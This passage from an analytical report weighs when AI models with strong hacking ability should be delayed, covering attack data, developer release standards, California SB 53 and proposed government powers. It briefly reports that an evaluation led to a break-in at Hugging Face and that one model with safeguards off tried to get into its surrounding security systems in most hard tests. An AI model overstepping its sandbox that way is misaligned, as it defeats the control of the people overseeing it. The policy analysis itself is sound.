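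Better detection could also explain part of the increase. After the FBI told companies how to recognize ARTEX, some presumably identified AI-assisted attacks that they would previously have recorded as ordinary. October was also full of alarming news about newly found flaws, including a decade-old one in the programming language PHP, and some experts called the month "Black October" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #84*). People who expect attacks are more likely to look for them, and may also see attacks that aren't there. Officials attributed most of the outages that hit US agencies and Microsoft platforms in November to technical faults, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026).

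Other attacks go uncounted. The FBI notes that attackers can change the labels that identify their tools. Sabin (2026) reports in *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* that the people who investigate break-ins were overwhelmed with attacks, flaws and false alarms by late October. AI developers can't supply a full count either. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, so its data probably understate what the most capable attackers are doing.

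### Data that would isolate a model's effect

The most useful missing information is which model the attackers used in each case. Investigators can sometimes find out because attackers make mistakes, as the ransomware group did when it revealed its methods by leaving its servers exposed. If investigators published the model's name whenever they recovered it, others could at least see whether GLM-5.3 appeared more often than its predecessors.

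Researchers would still need to know whether an older model would have done just as well. They could test this by copying the networks that attackers broke into and running the same framework against the copies with several models. If GLM-5.2 got in as often as GLM-5.3, the newer model added little to those attacks.

Monthly counts by type of attack would also help. GLM-5.3's main advantage is in building exploits, so its release should have increased attacks that use newly built exploits more than attacks that use stolen passwords. The numbers below are invented.

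| Type of attack | July | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen passwords | 200 | 500 | 2.5 times |
| Newly built exploits | 40 | 160 | 4 times |

If exploit attacks had grown only as fast as password attacks, there would have been 100 of them in October. The other 60 are an estimate of the model's effect. Attributing the entire rise in attacks to the model would give 420. The method assumes that both types would otherwise have grown at the same rate. The estimate is too low if the new model also helped with stolen passwords, and too high if Astra was behind some of the new exploits.

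Researchers could avoid relying on changing detection by running the same decoy systems all year and recording every attack on them. VulnCheck did something similar with OpenEMR, but only after it had published the flaws. Decoys set up before a model's release would show what changed afterwards, without depending on victims to notice and report a break-in.

### Whether the fear has come true

The autumn's attacks look much more like the milder possibility than like chaos. Attackers did not need a new zero-day for every target, and the NCSC saw them succeed mostly where organizations had neglected basic security. By the end of October, Lambert no longer thought "fine" quite described what was coming. He expected an expensive and difficult change in how the industry works with software, but still thought people would manage it.

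Attackers may have turned to passwords and old flaws because Project Glasswing's partners had patched some of the most valuable flaws by the time GLM-5.3 came out. In that case, the head start worked. It may also be that attackers never needed zero-days, because so many organizations leave easier ways in. If so, a longer head start for finding zero-days would have done little about the attacks that came, since patches don't protect a company from a leaked key.

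As in the earlier cost-benefit model, a few months without a disaster are poor evidence that the risk of one is low.

### Safeguarded and open releases

The NCSC blamed open models and resold access. Both weaken a developer's control over who uses its model, but resold access weakens it less. Someone who buys access to Fable 5 from an illegal reseller avoids the account checks but still needs a jailbreak to get past Anthropic's classifiers, and Anthropic can close the reseller's account.

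Z.ai can't do any of this to someone who has downloaded GLM-5.3. Based on Anthropic's own tests, Fasano and colleagues judged that the model's weak safeguards significantly increase the hacking ability available to malicious people, though they acknowledged that defenders can use the model too. The field data are consistent with their view but can't show how many extra attacks followed.

ARTEX kept spreading after its developer removed it from GitHub on 8 October following reports of abuse. The Hacker News cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, 90% of which first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belong to researchers and security teams, not attackers. Withdrawing the weights of an open model would probably work no better, because anyone can copy those too.

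A safeguarded release probably adds much less harm than an open release of an equally capable model, as long as the safeguards hold. The attacks of autumn 2026 are little reason to delay a well-safeguarded model further, because attackers had cheaper tools that were good enough for most of what they did. The attacks are a stronger reason to hesitate before publishing a model's weights, although nobody has measured how much GLM-5.3 contributed to them.

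## Proposed standards for when a delay is justified

AI developers and lawmakers have written criteria for when a model is too dangerous to release. These criteria show what informed people consider a good reason for a delay, though most of the writers have a commercial or political stake in them. A survey of independent experts would be a useful check, but nobody seems to have published one on when to delay a model over its hacking ability. The nearest substitute is the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), which describes a consensus among experts at the AI companies in this industry group.

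The texts contain five standards, and developers usually combine several of them. The table shows whether each standard, applied alone, would have kept the model from the public on the dates when Anthropic and OpenAI announced or ended a delay.

| Standard | Mythos Preview, 7 April | Fable 5, 9 June | Astra, 7 August | Astra, 3 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Probably | Probably | Yes, as a precaution | Yes |
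| Added risk over what is available | Yes | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| Adequate safeguards | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Progress in fixing flaws | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Expected damage | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Only the safeguards standard clearly fits what the two companies did.

### A capability threshold

Most developers' rules on hacking start from what the model can do. According to the Frontier Model Forum, capability tracks danger better than training compute does and is easier to measure than the risk itself. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the strictest consequence. If a model reaches the Critical capability level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls adequate for that level.

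OpenAI acted on this threshold in August as a precaution, but it continued some work on Astra, with smaller training runs and tests under stricter security. This complies with the framework only if the new security rules count as the required standard. In the 2025 text, OpenAI also said it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

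Mythos Preview had found zero-day vulnerabilities, so Anthropic would have had trouble ruling out that it met OpenAI's Critical level. But Anthropic's own *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, and none for hacking. The Forum's report, published 11 days before Anthropic rewrote the policy in February, still listed a cyber capability for the company that included discovering new chains of zero-day exploits, which Mythos Preview could do.

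A capability threshold can determine when to start a delay but not when to end it, because a model doesn't get worse at hacking during the delay and its successors will usually be better. OpenAI could never have released Astra under this standard alone.

### Added risk over what is already available

Amazon's threshold, in the Forum's summary, is "material uplift" for attackers beyond what other publicly available research or tools provide. To cross it, a model must enable a moderately skilled person to discover valuable new flaws and to automate the building and use of exploits.

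Mythos Preview probably met this description in April. It later built complete exploits on ExploitBench, which GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 could not do. By September, anyone could download GLM-5.3, so another model at Mythos Preview's level would have added much less to what attackers could do. Astra would still have added a lot, because it was far better than GLM-5.3 at carrying out long attacks.

This standard is the closest to common sense, since withholding what attackers can get elsewhere does little good. But it can let danger grow in small steps. Suppose a developer delays a model only if it raises attackers' success by at least 50% over the best public model. If each new model raises it by 20%, the developer can release five in a row without a delay, and attackers' success will rise to about 2.5 times its original level.

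A fixed baseline avoids this problem. When OpenAI chooses which kinds of risk to track, it asks whether people could already have caused the harm without frontier AI, using tools from, for example, 2021. However, under a fixed baseline, a model no better than GLM-5.3 would still count as a new danger, even though withholding it would protect hardly anyone.

### Adequate safeguards

Under OpenAI's framework, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or propose stronger safeguards or a narrower release. OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

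The group considers malicious users and misbehaving models separately. For malicious users, OpenAI can argue that the model refuses harmful requests, that monitors will catch abuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. For misbehavior, OpenAI can argue that the model stays within its instructions or that other systems will stop it. OpenAI tested for misbehavior with the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards off, tried to get into the surrounding security systems in 56% of these tests, while Astra tried in none.

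Anthropic applied much the same standard to Fable 5 in June, so both companies' delays ended once they judged their protections good enough.

"Sufficiently" has no number attached. Under OpenAI's framework, staff are supposed to set a pass mark for each safeguard, but on 1 September the company announced Astra's 91.5% refusal rate on test requests without giving a pass mark. If OpenAI had published one in August, outsiders could have seen that Astra passed at 90% or failed at 95%. Without a published mark, a company under pressure to launch can decide that whatever safeguards it has built are sufficient.

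### Progress in fixing flaws

Meta's framework comes closest to making a release depend on patches. A model meets one of its thresholds if it can find and reliably exploit critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software "before defenders can find and patch them". A developer could turn this into a rule for ending a delay by holding its model back until defenders had fixed a certain share of the flaws the model had found.

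Requiring even a modest share of the reported flaws to be patched before release would have delayed Mythos Preview for a very long time. Open-source maintainers had patched only 12% of them by November. At their pace since May, they would need nearly four more years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing new. OpenAI was still reporting two of Astra's zero-days to maintainers two days before launch, so requiring patches for those flaws would probably have delayed Astra too.

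A developer could also pass such a test by searching less, because reporting ten flaws leaves fewer of them unpatched than reporting 5,000. And a single project with no active maintainers could delay the release for everyone.

A better standard would cover only the most dangerous flaws in widely used software and set a latest release date. If Anthropic had applied its 90-day disclosure deadline to the whole delay, counting from the April announcement, it could have held Fable 5 back until 6 July at the latest, giving defenders up to 27 more days than they got.

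### Expected damage

A model crosses Google DeepMind's threshold if it gives attackers enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anthropic's policy goes further by requiring the company to explain in regular reports whether a model's benefits justify its risks, which is similar to the cost-benefit approach described earlier.

Comparing expected damage is right in principle, but nobody has published an estimate of it for Mythos Preview or Astra, so the comparison can't settle either case. Developers and lawmakers have published definitions of how bad an event must be to count as catastrophic. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on large AI developers, defines catastrophic risk with figures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's compliance rules use similar figures.

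| Text | People harmed | Financial damage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured in one incident | More than $1 billion in one incident |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 killed in one incident | $1 billion in one incident |
| Anthropic's compliance rules | More than 50 killed in one incident | $1 billion |

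In each text, reaching either figure is enough. The financial thresholds differ by a factor of at least 200, and OpenAI uses both. A loss the size of the $6.3 billion Binance theft would be far above California's threshold but far below the Preparedness Framework's. So would the hypothetical $60 billion disaster in the cost-benefit model, which justified a two-month delay even at a 1% chance each month. A developer that considered only losses of hundreds of billions of dollars would ignore many risks that justify a short delay.

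California's definition leaves a gap for hacking because it covers a cyberattack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face was roughly this kind of event, although the damage was presumably much smaller. A criminal who directs a model step by step through an attack on a bank might fall outside the definition, however much the bank loses. A criminal who names the bank and leaves the rest to the model is harder to classify.

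The law also doesn't require anyone to delay a release. According to a California Legislature analysis, the bill requires developers to disclose whether and how they manage catastrophic risks but sets no standard for doing so.

Counting only single incidents also leaves out a kind of harm that AI makes more likely. Suppose criminals use a model to break into 5,000 small companies and each loses $400,000. The losses total $2 billion, but no single incident approaches $1 billion unless a court treats the whole campaign as one. Most of the attacks of autumn 2026 were of this type, cheap and numerous. Google DeepMind's wording covers them better, because expected harm includes many small losses as well as rare large ones.

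### When rivals do not hold back

A developer may want to relax its standards if a rival has already released an equally dangerous model. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed this when another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.

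The clause was written for events like Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3. That model's safeguards are so easy to bypass or remove that almost any others would be stronger. The condition on overall risk is therefore the only one that would have limited OpenAI much. It should have been enough to rule out an unprotected release of Astra, because Astra was much better at hacking than GLM-5.3 and would have given attackers capabilities they didn't already have. OpenAI did not cite the clause when it released Astra.

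Anthropic dropped its pause commitment for a similar reason on 24 February 2026. The commitment had covered both development and deployment, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Semafor reported that one executive said it made no sense to make such promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons less to do with competitors. Its tests often left it unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. The US government had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth. And a single company might be unable to build the protections the most dangerous models would need, such as security against the world's best-equipped spies.

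Under its new policy, Anthropic promises to delay a model in two situations, both of which depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all its competitors have strong protections, it will wait until its own are at least as good. But both promises cover only models that can replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, so neither applies to a model that is merely very good at hacking.

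The lead condition would also suit a cyber delay. Anthropic could add a threshold for hacking capability and keep the same condition. It would have to delay a model while it was ahead, but could end the delay once an equally capable open-weight model was available.

Anthropic first gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on the day it dropped the pause commitment. Six weeks later, it withheld the model from the public although no rule required it to. So a company can delay a release without a binding promise. But Anthropic could have reversed the decision a week later without breaking its policy, and defenders can't rely on a head start that may end at any time.

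### Who should decide

Anthropic and OpenAI each chose when to start and end their delays. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* noted in August that no independent party oversaw these decisions. Under the cost-benefit model, a developer has a reason to end a delay too early. It also judges its own safeguards, and evidence about those safeguards matters most under the standard both companies used.

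In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed giving governments legal authority to block or deter dangerous releases, and cited the flaws Mythos Preview had found as a reason to act. Governments could use this power when a model posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The proposal covered four dangers, including attacks on critical infrastructure. Quartz (2026) reported that the proposal would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in research spending. A government could plausibly have used this power to stop an unprotected release of Mythos Preview in April.

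Two days after the proposal, the US government suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over a bypass that, by Anthropic's account, gave attackers nothing new. If Anthropic is right, weak evidence can lead a government to impose a delay as well as a company to end one.

This may help explain why Anthropic later drafted a much narrower power. A bill it had been circulating in Congress leaked on 16 October. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) adds that officials would have to prove this to a court.

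Requiring "imminent" harm would probably rule out most cyber delays. Before a release, no criminal has the model, and nobody can name the victim or the date of an attack. In April, the government could have shown that Mythos Preview built exploits for major browsers, but it could hardly have shown that a billion-dollar attack was about to happen. By the time it could prove that, attackers would already have the model. For Astra, officials could have pointed to a working browser attack built in 41 hours, but they would still have needed to show that somebody was about to use one.

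In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that Anthropic's bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act already before Congress, and that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. Anthropic promised to revise the bill, but the wording it called imprecise was about overriding state laws, so the imminence test may remain.

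Amodei returned to the subject in his November essay, where he proposed giving the government power to block risky training. That power would not by itself keep a finished model off the market. More relevant to a cyber delay are his proposals for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies, who could check a developer's claims about its safeguards before a launch. He opposes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, but that view is compatible with delaying one model while its developer improves the safeguards.

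Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company is shaping the rules to protect itself from competitors. The charge has some merit when applied to a cyber delay, because a law requiring lasting safeguards would be hardest on developers of open-weight models, who compete with Anthropic and can't keep their safeguards in place after release. But Anthropic would also have been among the first companies such a law held back, since it had the strongest hacking model in April. The charge is a good reason to have someone other than Anthropic write the test, but a weaker reason to have no test.

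Other critics doubt that Anthropic would restrain itself. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reported that the organizers cited the dropped pause commitment. The statement is mainly about self-improving AI, and Anthropic did withhold Mythos Preview after dropping the commitment. Still, if the signers are right about the company's incentives, the public shouldn't rely on it to withhold a model again when a delay costs more.

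The White House has so far preferred voluntary commitments. Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 under an accord they signed in September, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. An auditor could establish whether a misuse classifier works as well as its developer believes, which would partly fix the weakness in the safeguards standard. But if the auditor found a serious problem, the accord is voluntary, so the decision to delay the launch would presumably still rest with the company.

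No American rule would have bound Z.ai in the same way. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A cyber delay protects people for longer if rivals also wait, so a reliable way to check that a foreign developer had held back a model would make such delays more worthwhile, though the letter was not about hacking.
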